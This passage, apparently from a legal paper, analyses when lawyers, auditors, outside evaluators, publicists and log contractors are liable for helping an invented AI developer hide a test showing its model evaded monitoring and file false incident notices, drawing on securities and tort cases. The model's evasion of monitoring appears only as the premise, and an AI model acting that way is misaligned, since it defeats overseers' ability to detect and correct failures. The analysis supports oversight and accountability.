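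Lower courts have also disagreed about how to apply *Taamneh*. Freshfields' *What exactly is aiding and abetting anyway* attributes the disagreement to whether the plaintiff alleges active misconduct or a failure to act. Commentary on Lawfare notes that the justices moved from the *Halberstam* framework towards criminal law's limits on aiding and abetting. Justice Jackson cautioned in *Taamneh* that its general principles "do not necessarily translate to other contexts". A state court that applies its own tort law to an AI auditor could therefore give the *Halberstam* factors more weight.

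### How much the helper must know

Lawyers call the state of mind that a law requires "scienter". Four levels of scienter matter here, and the evaluator in the invented case could have acted with any of them, depending on how the developer asked it to drop the test result.

| State of mind | What it means | How the evaluator might show it | Enough for aiding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The helper knows that the client is committing a wrong | The developer explains that the result must disappear before the state sees it | Yes, if the help is substantial |
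| Willful blindness | The helper suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it | The evaluator suspects concealment and tells the developer not to explain | Usually, because courts treat it much like knowledge |
| Recklessness | The helper disregards an obvious risk of wrongdoing | The request comes without a reason just before a filing, and the evaluator asks nothing | Usually not in tort; yes in some government actions |
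| Negligence | The helper fails to take reasonable care | The evaluator believes a weak excuse that a careful expert would have checked | No |

The difference between willful blindness and recklessness is often hard to prove. A willfully blind evaluator takes some step to avoid learning the answer, such as canceling a call in which the developer planned to explain the request, while a reckless one just doesn't ask. If liability requires knowledge, a helper has some reason to ask as little as possible.

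Criminal aiding usually requires more than knowledge. Just Security describes the standard as an intentional act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1938 that the helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", and the Supreme Court still uses that formula.

Helpers rarely put their intent in writing, but prosecutors and plaintiffs can rely on circumstantial evidence, such as an unusually high fee, an instruction to keep a conversation out of email, or an accurate description of the incident that was removed from a later draft. A lawyer's defense that he only wanted to be paid and did not care whether the deception succeeded would be weak if the document he wrote had no use except to deceive.

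### The lower standard in securities cases

Congress has set a lower standard for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling securities, but it does not mention aiding. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the section therefore creates no civil liability for aiders, and it reaffirmed that reading in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026).

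Congress responded in 1995 by adding section 20(e), which let the SEC, but not private investors, sue anyone who "knowingly" gave substantial assistance to a securities violation. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act changed the wording to "knowingly or recklessly". The SEC can now win without proving that the aider knew the client was committing fraud, but it must show that the aider disregarded an obvious danger of fraud, which is more than ordinary carelessness.

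*SEC v. Apuzzo* (2012) concerned what counts as substantial assistance. Joseph Apuzzo was the chief financial officer of Terex, a construction equipment maker. The SEC alleged that he helped a customer, United Rentals, inflate its profits. United Rentals sold used equipment to a finance company and leased it back for a short time. Terex guaranteed the finance company against losses when the equipment was resold, and United Rentals secretly promised to cover Terex's losses. That promise left United Rentals with a risk that its accounts treated as gone, so it booked the profit too early. According to the SEC, Apuzzo knew the purpose of the scheme, signed the agreements, and approved inflated invoices that disguised the payments to Terex.

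The trial judge dismissed the case against Apuzzo because he had not been a sufficiently direct, or "proximate," cause of the harm. The federal appeals court in New York reversed. It reasoned that an investor suing for compensation must connect the defendant to a loss, but the SEC sues to deter violations and need not prove that connection. The court asked instead whether Apuzzo had associated himself with the fraud, taken part in it as something he wished to bring about, and tried to make it succeed. It also held that strong evidence of knowledge reduces how much assistance the SEC must show, which anticipated the balancing in *Taamneh*.

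The 2010 amendment is hard to reconcile with that test, because a person who merely disregards a risk of fraud does not obviously wish to bring the fraud about. The *Apuzzo* court did not have to resolve the problem, because the conduct predated the amendment and the SEC had alleged actual knowledge.

For AI developers, section 20(e) matters only if providing false safety information also violates securities law. A developer could commit such a violation by falsely telling investors that its monitoring has never failed in order to raise money, even if its shares do not trade on an exchange. A false confidential notice to a state emergency agency probably would not be a securities violation by itself, since investors never see it.

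### The five helpers

We assume for now that a court would allow an aiding claim over both the missing incident report and the false notices, the developer's main violations in the invented case.

The lawyer is the easiest helper to hold liable. He knew what had happened and wrote the false notice that deceived the state, so his help was direct and necessary. The result would change if the developer had hidden the altered logs from him, because he would lack knowledge, or if he had drafted an accurate notice and the developer's managers had rewritten it. Advising that an event falls outside the legal definition of an incident is ordinary legal work if he honestly believes the advice. But that belief would not excuse a statement that the monitoring worked when he knew it had failed.

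The auditor also knew the truth, but if the developer had already sent the notices, the clean report could not have helped it send them. A plaintiff could compare the auditor to Linda Hamilton, who handled the proceeds after each burglary, and argue that the report kept the concealment going. But Hamilton helped for years and Welch could count on her each time, so a single audit report is weaker evidence unless the auditor had promised a clean report beforehand or signed one every year. The claim is simpler if it concerns a later wrong, such as the developer publishing the audit summary to support a false claim of compliance.

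The evaluator's liability depends on what it knew. Delivering an edited write-up is an act, so the evaluator could not claim to be a mere bystander. It is not an aider if the developer said the test was badly designed and the evaluator believed it, but it probably is one if the developer said the result would alarm regulators. Even then, it may have aided only a misleading summary of the risk assessment. To hold the evaluator liable for aiding the false notices as well, a plaintiff would have to show that it knew about them and that its edited work helped make them believable.

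On these facts, the publicist is not liable for aiding. She spread the falsehood widely, but she neither knew nor suspected that it was false, and carelessness would not make her liable. If an engineer tells her the truth a week later and she keeps sending the statement to journalists, she has knowledge from that day on, and each new mailing helps the developer mislead people.

The contractor knew of the altered entries but only continued to store them. That is close to the conduct in *Taamneh*, and the AI laws gave the contractor no duty to report. A contract might require it to report tampering to its client, but the client already knew. A wider duty might not make the contractor liable either, because the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Taamneh* that a duty would not have turned the platforms' distant inaction into substantial assistance. The contractor's position would be much worse if it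 deleted the entries at the developer's request or accepted extra money to keep them from an auditor.

If the auditor or the lawyer is liable, the liability could extend beyond the report. Under *Halberstam*, a person who assists one tort can also be liable for other torts that were a foreseeable risk of it. Suppose the developer keeps using the model carelessly, and it later injures someone in the same way as before. The injured person could argue that the later tort was a foreseeable result of hiding the first failure. The lawyer would reply that drafting a notice is only distantly connected to operating a model, and a court might well agree.

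### Can someone aid a breach of a statute that names only developers?

An aiding claim might fail before a court considers any of these facts, because the AI laws impose duties and penalties on developers and do not mention aiding. California's Attorney General could face this problem, for example, in suing the lawyer for helping the developer breach SB 53.

The lawyer's best argument is that legislators know how to write laws that cover helpers and did not do so here. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about a federal law in *Cisco*. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology that China used to find and persecute them. One of them sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act for aiding torture. The Act applies to a person who "subjects" someone to torture, and the majority held that it does not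 cover aiding because it does not mention it. The justices therefore did not have to decide whether the help was substantial.

California's SB 53 strengthens the point because it omits the penalties for auditors that the earlier SB 1047 contained. SB 53 also exempts smaller developers from its penalties, so general aiding rules could penalize a small consulting firm for helping a larger developer tell a lie that a small developer could tell without penalty. In New York and Illinois, a private plaintiff would face the further objection that an aiding suit based only on the statute would get around the legislature's express refusal to create a private right of action.

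The Attorney General's best reply relies on the difference between federal and state courts. *Cisco* interprets federal statutes, and its other holding, about claims under international law, rests on the limited power of federal judges to create new rights to sue. State courts interpret their own statutes and have long developed tort law themselves. Legislators draft statutes with that in mind, and all three AI laws preserve remedies under other law. A state court could therefore read the statute as defining the developer's duty and apply the ordinary rule on aiding to decide who else is responsible for the breach. Otherwise, a lawyer who devised the entire deception could owe nothing, while the client that followed his advice paid the penalty.

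Justice Jackson's separate opinion in *Cisco*, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, gives some support to a more flexible reading. She rejected the idea that a statute must contain the "magic words" aid and abet to cover aiders. But she agreed that the torture statute did not cover them, because there is no general presumption that a statute does. Under her approach, SB 53 would penalize helpers only if something in its text or structure extended the penalty to them, and that is hard to find in a clause about large frontier developers.

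The lawyer therefore has the better argument against paying the statutory penalty. The preserved remedies are more useful if the developer's conduct was also wrongful under another law. A lie that induces a customer to buy a dangerous service may be common-law fraud, and a person who knowingly helps with fraud can be liable under the ordinary rule. The customer could then use the AI statute as evidence of what the developer had to disclose, without asking the court to extend the statute's penalties.

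That approach has limits in the invented case. The false notice went confidentially to state agencies, so a customer who never saw it would struggle to prove that it caused a loss. The approach also would not normally work for the missing 72-hour report, because only the AI statute requires that report.

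## Helpers who never speak to the public

A silent helper is an outsider who works on a false document but whose name never reaches the people deceived by it. Any words the helper wrote are presented as someone else's.

A silent helper can contribute in three ways:

- It can write words that another party issues, as the lawyer did with the notice.
- It can supply the means of deception, such as a false invoice or a test write-up with a result missing. The evaluator did this.
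- It can know of the deception and say nothing, like the contractor that stored the altered logs.

A ghostwriter and a supplier both act, so the legal dispute is usually over whether the victims relied on what they did. Someone who only stays silent has done nothing the victims could rely on, so a claim against that person depends on whether the law required them to speak.

American courts have worked out these distinctions mostly in cases under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against securities fraud. Paragraph (b) of the rule forbids making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. Paragraphs (a) and (c) forbid fraudulent schemes and practices. Section 10(b), the statute behind the rule, does not mention private lawsuits, but judges have read it to allow investors to sue. These cases apply directly to an AI developer's helpers only when false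 safety information misleads investors, but a state court or legislature dealing with other helpers would probably consult these cases.

### A bank that put off an awkward question

In 1986 and 1988, a public building authority in Colorado Springs sold $26 million of bonds to pay for improvements at a planned development. Liens on the land secured the bonds, so buyers depended on an appraisal of the land. Central Bank was the indenture trustee, which looks after bondholders' interests. The bank's own appraiser thought the 1988 values looked optimistic for the local market and suggested that an outside appraiser check them. After exchanging letters with the developer, the bank agreed to delay the check until the end of the year, six months after the 1988 sale closed. The authority defaulted before the check was complete.

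Two buyers who held $2.1 million of the bonds sued. They accused the bank only of aiding the fraud and conceded that it had not deceived anyone itself. A federal appeals court let the claim go ahead because a jury could find that the bank had been reckless and that the delay had substantially assisted the fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by 5 votes to 4 in *Central Bank v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), which ended private suits for aiding fraud under section 10(b).

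The majority relied mainly on the statute's silence about aiding, but it also noted that Congress had included aiders in some statutes and left them out of others. None of the private rights of action that Congress expressly put in the 1934 Act covers aiders, so the majority inferred that Congress would not have included them in this right of action either.

The U.S. Supreme Court also thought private suits against people who aid fraud could do harm. It reasoned that unclear rules would lead professionals to spend large sums defending and settling cases. They might then avoid new or small clients, whose collapse could bring on a lawsuit, or raise their fees, which investors would ultimately pay. The opinion cites a senator's assertion that in 83 percent of Rule 10b-5 cases the major accounting firms paid $8 in legal fees for every $1 in claims. That is weak evidence for so broad a worry,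 and the majority acknowledged policy arguments on the other side.

Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent that all 11 federal appeals courts to consider the question had allowed these suits. He also warned that the majority's reasoning would stop the SEC from suing aiders. The agency had made aiding claims in 15 percent of its civil enforcement proceedings in fiscal year 1992.

Section 20(e), added in 1995, lets the SEC sue those who aid securities violations, but it does not give investors the same right. It treats an aider as having violated the securities laws "to the same extent as the person" it assisted. The Supreme Court has since cited Congress's decision not to expand private suits as a reason to keep those suits narrow. If the same events happened today, the SEC could try to show that the bank had recklessly assisted a fraud, but the bondholders still could not bring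 that claim.

After *Central Bank*, investors can hold an outsider such as a lawyer, accountant or bank liable only as a primary violator. The outsider must itself make a material misstatement, and an investor must rely on it. Later cases are largely about who meets that test.

### Deceptions that investors never saw

*Stoneridge Investment Partners v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008) protects many helpers who supply the means of deception. The U.S. Supreme Court summarized that ruling in *Lorenzo v. SEC* as holding that private plaintiffs could not sue over "undisclosed deceptions" on which they could not have relied. Reliance means the deception influenced what the investor did. An investor can hardly rely on a sham document that stayed in a company's files.

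In *Apuzzo*, the SEC alleged that an executive approved inflated invoices. Investors saw United Rentals' profit figure but presumably never saw an invoice, so under *Stoneridge* they would have had great difficulty suing him. The SEC could sue him anyway because it does not have to prove reliance.

This is a strict view of causation. A false invoice is meant to make a false profit figure look genuine, and investors do rely on that figure. But if that indirect connection were enough, investors could sue almost any supplier whose paperwork was used in a company's accounts, and each supplier would have to defend itself by contesting claims about what it knew.

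An evaluator that removes a result from its write-up is in much the same position as the executive. Suppose a developer tells investors that no outside test found signs of evasion. The investors rely on the developer's statement and never see the write-up. The evaluator has a weaker defense if the developer names it and quotes its conclusion, because investors can then argue that they relied on the evaluator.

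### Who "makes" a statement

A ghostwriter's words reach the audience, so the ghostwriter must instead argue that the words belonged to someone else. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that defense in *Janus Capital Grp., Inc. v. Traders* (2011).

Janus Capital Group created a family of mutual funds and owned the adviser that managed them, but the funds belonged to a separate legal entity with its own board. The funds' prospectuses suggested that the adviser would discourage market timing, a kind of short-term trading that is legal but harms a fund's other investors. In September 2003, New York's Attorney General alleged that Janus Capital Group had secretly arranged to allow it. Investors withdrew money from the funds, and the group's share price fell from $17.68 to $13.50 in less than a month. The group's own shareholders sued the group and the adviser over the prospectuses.

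All the officers of the funds were also officers of the adviser, and the shareholders argued that the adviser had been significantly involved in preparing the prospectuses. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled for the adviser, 5–4. It held that the "maker" of a statement is the person or entity with ultimate authority over it, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. Anyone else can only suggest what to say. The opinion compares the adviser to a speechwriter, who may draft every word of a speech, though the speaker controls it and takes the blame for it.

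The majority reasoned that the decision follows from *Central Bank*. If drafting a statement counted as making it, investors could sue a ghostwriter as a primary violator for the same help that no longer supported an aiding claim. Faegre Drinker (2011), a law firm, summarizes this as a concern that a broader reading would effectively overrule *Central Bank*.

The result favors outside lawyers. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits Scope of Primary Liability Under Federal Securities Laws* concludes that investors cannot sue a professional as a primary violator for drafting someone else's public statement. *Lies Without Liars?*, an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, describes how a firm can cause a lie to appear in a document without making a misrepresentation. If the company that issues the document believes it, investors may have no one to sue for fraud under paragraph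 (b), because the company did not know the statement was false and the person who did know was not its maker.

It is harder to decide whether a named evaluator made a statement. Under the opinion, attribution is strong evidence of who made a statement, which counts against an evaluator whose signed report appears in a developer's announcement. But the test also depends on who had authority over publication, and the developer decides whether to publish the report. An evaluator probably makes the statement if it approves the final text and agrees to its release under its own name, but probably doesn't if it sends its results to a client that later paraphrases them on its own website.

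### Passing on someone else's lie

Francis Lorenzo was the director of investment banking at a small brokerage. His only banking client, Waste2Energy, was trying to turn solid waste into clean energy. In June 2009 the company reported assets of about $14 million, more than $10 million of it in intellectual property. By early October it had publicly written off the intellectual property and put its total assets at $370,552. Lorenzo knew this when he emailed two potential investors about the company's debt offering on October 14, but he told them the company had $10 million in "confirmed assets".

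Lorenzo's boss supplied the content and Lorenzo pasted it into the emails, so the appeals court decided that, under *Janus*, Lorenzo had not made the statements. But he signed the emails with his own name and title, and invited the investors to call him with questions. The SEC fined him $15,000 and barred him from the securities industry for life.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the finding against him in 2019. It held that a person who knowingly sends false statements to investors, intending to defraud them, can violate paragraphs (a) and (c) even if someone else made the statements. The Court considered sending the emails to be itself a scheme and a fraudulent practice. The majority acknowledged that some cases would be borderline, and said that a mailroom clerk, for example, would typically not be liable.

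Lorenzo argued that he was at most an aider, whom the SEC could have pursued under section 20(e). The majority replied that this would often fail, because section 20(e) applies only if someone else committed a primary violation. If the maker of a false statement did not know it was false, there may be no primary violation, and a person who knowingly spread it would escape liability. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected in dissent that the ruling eliminated the distinction *Janus* had drawn. The dissenters also stressed that private plaintiffs cannot sue aiders, so whether someone is classed as an aider or a primary violator affects who may bring a case, as the law firm Akin Gump notes.

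Suppose the developer in the invented case repeats its false claim about monitoring in a document for investors, and the lawyer drafts that document too. Under the four cases, he would be safer from private suits than the publicist, though he is more to blame, because he had no contact with investors. They cannot sue him as an aider, he did not make the statement, and he gave his draft only to his client. They might call the drafting a scheme, but they would still have to show that they relied on something he did. The publicist wrote none of the document, but she could face a private suit if she learned the truth and then emailed it to investors under her own name.

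### The auditor who signs

An auditor cannot use the ghostwriter's defense, because readers are supposed to rely on the auditor's name. The auditor can instead argue that it only gave an opinion.

The leading case on that argument is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* (2015), which interpreted section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 lets investors sue over false statements in a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. The statement "the coffee is hot" is false if the coffee is cold, but "I think the coffee is hot" is an opinion and does not become an untrue statement of fact merely because the coffee is cold.

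An opinion can still lead to liability in three situations:

1. The speaker does not actually believe it.
2. It contains a supporting fact that is untrue.
3. It leaves out facts whose absence misleads a reasonable reader about the opinion.

The Ninth Circuit's *Hunt v. PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2025) extended this test to auditors. Bloom Energy made fuel-cell servers, sold them to banks, leased them back, and subleased them to customers. It booked revenue when it sold a server to a bank. Accounting standards allowed this only if, among other conditions, the lease covered less than 75 percent of the server's remaining useful life. Bloom estimated that the servers would last 15 to 21 years, and its leases typically ran for 6 to 10 years, so a typical lease covered at most 67 percent of a server's estimated life. If a server lasted only 12 years, a 10-year lease would exceed the limit.

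PwC audited Bloom's accounts for 2016 and 2017 and wrote that "in our opinion" they presented the company's finances fairly. Bloom raised $284.3 million in its 2018 share offering. PwC later noticed a problem with the accounting, and Bloom reclassified some leases. The day after Bloom revised its accounts, its share price fell 13.8 percent.

On appeal, the investors dropped their claim that PwC's opinion was itself false or misleading. They argued instead that PwC had become responsible for the errors in the accounts by certifying them. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. Bloom's managers prepared the accounts, and PwC gave an opinion on them after an audit. The judges held that an auditor is not liable for an opinion it sincerely holds, unless one of the *Omnicare* exceptions applies. They also noted that the investors had not identified any warning signs that PwC ignored.

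Section 11 already lets an accountant escape liability by showing that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe what it certified. PwC never had to raise this defense, because the investors had not identified any statement of fact that PwC made. The ruling therefore lets an auditor win before anyone examines how careful it was. Kathrein, who represented the investors, argues in *Your Rights at Risk* that the ruling could make it nearly impossible to hold auditors accountable for false accounts in a public offering. He probably overstates the effect, since the investors had abandoned their best argument. But other plaintiffs may fare no better. Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Confirms Securities Act of 1933 Does Not Impose Strict Liability* (2025) notes that the federal appeals court in New York also treats audit reports as opinions. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined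 to review *Hunt*, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*.

Section 11 would not normally apply to an AI safety audit, which is not part of a registration statement. If a court borrowed the test, though, the auditor in the invented case would face a serious risk of liability. It certified compliance while knowing of the deception, so it did not believe its own opinion. However, the Ninth Circuit describes this exception in two ways. In one passage, the speaker must be insincere and a supporting fact must also be untrue, while a later passage lists these conditions separately. Under the stricter version, an insincere auditor that gave no false reasons might escape liability.

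Illinois makes that less likely by requiring audit reports to describe the methods used and the information reviewed. Whether a developer "substantially complied" is a matter of opinion, but an auditor that falsely claims to have read the monitoring logs has misstated a fact, even if it sincerely believes its conclusion. If the report doesn't mention the logs, a reader could argue that a clean opinion on monitoring implies that someone looked at them.

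### When silence breaks the law

Keeping quiet is usually lawful. In *Central Bank*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited its earlier ruling that a person who trades on inside information without disclosing it does not violate section 10(b) unless that person has an independent duty to disclose. Rule 10b-5 forbids leaving out facts needed to keep a statement from being misleading, but this applies to people who have made a statement, and the log contractor has made none to investors or the state.

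Congress has imposed a duty to speak on financial auditors of public companies. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, added in 1995, an auditor that finds signs of an illegal act must determine whether one probably occurred. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell management and make sure that the board's audit committee knows. The auditor must also report its conclusions to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior managers do not deal with it properly, and their failure would justify resigning or departing from a standard audit report.

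The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and must give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy, it must send its own report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns. The law protects the auditor from private suits over what it says in that report, and the SEC can seek penalties if the auditor willfully fails to send it.

Lawyers have a weaker duty under the SEC's Part 205 rules, which the agency adopted in 2003 after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. A lawyer who represents a public company before the SEC and sees evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer. If the response is inadequate, the lawyer must go to the board or one of its independent committees. The lawyer may then tell the SEC in some circumstances, for example to prevent a violation likely to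 cause investors substantial financial injury, but does not have to. Only the SEC can enforce these rules.

Investors and regulators depend on a financial auditor to check the company, so warning the SEC is part of the auditor's job. A company, by contrast, needs to speak candidly to its lawyer to get useful advice, including advice on how to stop breaking the law. If every admission might reach a regulator, managers might not seek that advice.

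### What a duty for AI evaluators would require

The three AI laws impose no such duty on evaluators. A legislature could borrow from section 10A to create one, but it would have to change the trigger. The obvious trigger, learning of a critical safety incident, would miss much of what evaluators see, because the definition excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it. In the invented case, the developer's misconduct was hiding the result of such a test.

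A better rule would also require an evaluator to act when it learns that a developer has misdescribed or concealed the evaluator's results. The evaluator already knows what it found, so it would not have to investigate its client. It would need to see the final risk summary before publication, or at least compare the published version with its records.

The evaluator could report first to a senior officer or the board, and then to the state if the developer did nothing. But the developer's incident reports to the state are confidential, so an evaluator cannot check whether the developer sent one. Section 10A solves the same problem by making the company give its auditor a copy of the notice. An AI law could likewise make the developer give the evaluator a copy of its report, but let it black out details the evaluator does not need to know.

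Confidentiality agreements would still discourage reporting. A contract cannot normally override a statutory duty, but an evaluator that volunteers information without such a duty may be sued for breach of contract. A small firm might keep quiet just to avoid the legal bill. The law would therefore need to bar enforcement of any term that forbids the required report and protect evaluators that report in good faith. It could still let developers keep model weights and dangerous technical details secret, since an evaluator can report that a result is missing without explaining how to reproduce it.

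Developers could also use contracts to limit what an evaluator learns, by giving it less access, or to take back its records when the work ends. Or they could stop hiring evaluators, since none of the three states requires outside testing, though a large developer's transparency reports would reveal the change.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and it can extend to an expert whom the lawyer hires to help give that advice. A developer might therefore have its law firm commission a risky test and then claim that the results are privileged. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, such as whether the model evaded monitoring, or communications made to further a crime or fraud. But a dispute over those limits could take months, and an incident report is due within days. A legislature could avoid some of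 these disputes by prohibiting developers from commissioning tests through their lawyers when the tests support a published risk assessment.

The lawyer who drafts incident notices fits the Part 205 approach better. If the lawyer reported internally to the board, directors would learn that managers planned to deceive the state, and the client could still get confidential advice about whether an event qualified as a reportable incident. Reporting to them would achieve little if they already knew about the plan.

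### Should silent helpers be exempt from private suits?

Defenders of the exemption can argue that victims did not rely on the silent helper, that the company that lied can compensate them, that the government can punish the helper, and that private suits would also burden honest professionals. Each argument has some force, but some apply to AI better than others.

Requiring reliance makes sense if the wrong is abusing someone's trust, because a reader who has never heard of a law firm has not trusted it. But readers do rely on what a document says, and a ghostwriter who invents the content causes that reliance as much as the company that signs it. This argument applies less to a minor supplier, whose contribution might not have changed anything the reader saw. Many victims of a false incident notice could not show reliance even in a claim against the developer, because only the agency reads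 the notice.

The argument that the developer can pay compensation is stronger for AI cases than for many securities frauds, because large frontier developers have high revenue by definition. The argument fails if the developer is insolvent or honestly repeated a lie that the helper invented. *Lorenzo* recognized a similar gap in the SEC's aiding claim. Compensation also does little to deter a helper who expects the developer to pay for everything.

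The premise about government enforcement is the weakest for AI. The federal exemption is easier to defend because the SEC can sue aiders, but the state AI laws give attorneys general no comparable claim. Copying *Central Bank* without the 1995 statute would leave a lawyer who writes a false incident notice with little to fear from private plaintiffs or the state.

Private suits could also make it harder for developers to get outside tests. Few firms may be able to evaluate a frontier model, and a small one could run out of money before a court decided whether it had known of a deception. The U.S. Supreme Court had a similar fear that new companies would struggle to find advisers. Requiring actual knowledge would protect honest evaluators at trial, but they would still have to pay for their defense until then. A legislature could reduce that cost by requiring plaintiffs to identify, at the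 start, the false document and the evidence that the helper knew it was false.

That protection would also shut out some people with good cases. The evidence against a silent helper is usually in drafts and private messages that an outsider cannot get before suing, but an attorney general can often demand documents during an investigation. A state that exempts silent helpers from private suits would need to give its attorney general the power to sue them, as Congress did with the SEC.

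## Enforcement by attorneys general and regulators

Private plaintiffs can rarely sue a silent helper, so if anyone brings the case, it will usually be an attorney general, a regulator or a criminal prosecutor. The argument for relying on them has five premises:

1. Officials can compel evidence while they are still investigating. A private plaintiff usually has to file a detailed complaint first.
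2. Officials receive the confidential incident reports, which investors and customers never see.
3. They can act before a false report has led to any injury.
4. They do not have to prove that a victim relied on the helper or lost money.
5. They can decline weak cases, because they don't earn fees from the cases they bring.

If all five premises hold, the government can reach guilty helpers whom private plaintiffs can't, and honest helpers spend less on defending themselves. But the premises describe powers that an agency may lack the money, knowledge or will to use.

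### Compelling evidence on a limited budget

In the invented case, an attorney general could demand the evaluator's first draft, the auditor's notes and the contractor's access records before deciding whether to sue anyone. The state could also sue the developer first and add helpers later. California court rules, for example, let the state replace the "Doe" defendants in its complaint against OpenAI with real names once it learns who else was responsible. California lawyers routinely include Doe defendants, though, so including them here does not suggest that the Attorney General has a helper in mind.

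Public agencies have limited staff to review all this evidence. The SEC has the longest record to judge by, because Congress expressly authorized it in 1995 to pursue those who aid securities fraud. In 2010 Congress told its investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study whether investors should be able to sue aiders too. GAO's *Securities Fraud Liability of Secondary Actors* (2011) sets out the arguments on both sides without endorsing either. Supporters of private suits argued that the SEC, with its limited resources, could not bring cases over most securities frauds. Opponents replied that the SEC had used its powers vigorously. The study does not resolve this disagreement, because GAO did not count the SEC's cases against aiders.

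According to GAO, the SEC recovered about $45 million from the two suppliers in *Stoneridge*, whose sham deals had helped the cable company Charter Communications inflate its revenue. It also recovered $440 million from those who helped Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, commit fraud. Both frauds were prominent, however, and an agency may not pursue the helpers in more obscure cases.

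An attorney general with a few AI lawyers would face a similar choice between suing the developer and suing the auditor. Even if California had adopted SB 1047's $50,000 fine for an auditor's first violation, the fine might not have covered the cost of a contested lawsuit. The office would do better to sue only the developer, which can owe far more. A legislature could reduce this bias toward suing developers by letting the state recover its investigation costs from any helper it defeats in court.

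### Confidential reports and the expertise to read them

In California and New York, incident notices go to agencies other than the attorney general's office. The attorney general can sue over a notice, but the office's staff may not see a suspicious one unless someone passes it on.

A false notice also looks much like a true one. An official has no reason to doubt a claim that monitoring worked as intended unless there is something to compare it with, such as an evaluator's result or a tip from someone who saw the altered logs. And the notice does not show who drafted it. Legislators could require developers to name the outsiders who helped prepare a report, much as federal tax law requires paid preparers to sign the returns they prepare. Under such a rule, the lawyer in the invented case would know that his name was in the state's files next to a statement he knew to be false.

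Giving an agency the expertise for these cases is hard. To prove that a developer failed to report an incident, officials may have to show that a model's deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Many of the people who can make that judgment work for developers or evaluation firms. An agency can hire an evaluator as an expert witness, but the field is so small that the expert may have worked for the developer or compete with the evaluator under investigation.

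Cases about lying require less technical expertise than cases about poor judgment. A judge does not need to understand how models evade monitoring to see that a lawyer knew the monitoring had failed and wrote that it had worked. An agency with few technical staff would be wise to start with cases against helpers who knowingly lied, and to leave disputes over testing methods until it has more experience.

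### Bringing a case without a victim

The fourth premise matters more for AI than for securities, because only government officials read a false incident notice. It still matters in securities cases. The SEC obtained its $45 million from Charter's suppliers in actions dated 2006 and 2007, but investors who sued the same two companies lost in 2008 for lack of reliance.

Victims may recover less if they rely on the government instead of private suits. In comments to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), supporters of private suits contrasted the SEC's $440 million from Enron's helpers with the $7.3 billion that investors recovered in private suits. GAO notes that the investors' claim rested on a legal theory that courts later rejected, so investors could not count on repeating that result today. Since 2002, the SEC has been able to add civil penalties to the money it returns to victims.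 From 2002 to February 2010, it obtained orders for $9.5 billion in unlawful profits, collected $9.1 billion and distributed $6.9 billion to investors.

Officials don't need a victim, so they can in principle act before a false safety report contributes to an accident. But in two federal cases, prosecutors punished corporate helpers more than a decade after the helpers did the work.

### The engineers behind Volkswagen's test software

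IAV is a German company that engineers systems for carmakers. Volkswagen owned half of its shares and was its largest customer, according to Supply Chain Dive. According to the government's account, reported in *IAV to plead guilty to felony, pay $35 million U.S. fine* (Vellequette, 2018), a Volkswagen employee asked an IAV employee in November 2006 to help design software for a diesel engine.

The software was a "defeat device" that made the cars meet pollution limits during official tests but not in ordinary driving. According to the Associated Press' *US* (2018), IAV engineers traveled to a California test facility in 2006 and 2007 to check whether the software worked.

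American regulators disclosed the scheme in 2015. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017 and agreed to pay $2.8 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. IAV agreed to plead guilty in December 2018, twelve years after Volkswagen asked for its help and more than three years after the disclosure.

IAV pleaded guilty to one felony count of conspiracy covering violations of the Clean Air Act and wire fraud between 2005 and 2015 (Gardner Business Media, *IAV Pleads Guilty in U.S. to Helping VW Cheat on Diesel Emissions*). A federal judge in Detroit ordered it to pay $35 million and accept an independent compliance monitor for two years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *IAV GmbH Sentenced to Pay $35 Million Criminal Fine* links IAV's role to about 335,000 vehicles, so the fine was roughly $104 per vehicle.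 Volkswagen's criminal penalty was 80 times IAV's total fine. In its announcement, IAV (2018) stressed that prosecutors had noted its minor role.

IAV helped silently, so people who bought the cars would have struggled to show that they had relied on it. The prosecutors did not have to show reliance, because a conspiracy charge depends on an agreement to break the law. An evaluator that agreed with a developer to hide a test result from a federal agency could face the same kind of charge.

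The case supports the fourth premise and weakens the third. The government reached a helper whom private plaintiffs would probably have missed, but only after the cars had been on the road for years. It was also enforcing a clear federal environmental law, and no comparable federal law governs AI safety reports.

### The consultants who advised Purdue Pharma

McKinsey, a management consulting firm, advised Purdue Pharma on selling OxyContin, an addictive opioid painkiller. In 2013 it recommended steps to "turbocharge" sales, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey* (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) reports that prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice and with conspiring to misbrand a drug, an offense under federal drug law.

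Martin Elling, a former senior partner at McKinsey, agreed to plead guilty to obstruction for destroying documents about the firm's work for Purdue and faced up to a year in prison, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *McKinsey Agrees to Pay $650 Million to Settle Inquiry Into Work*.

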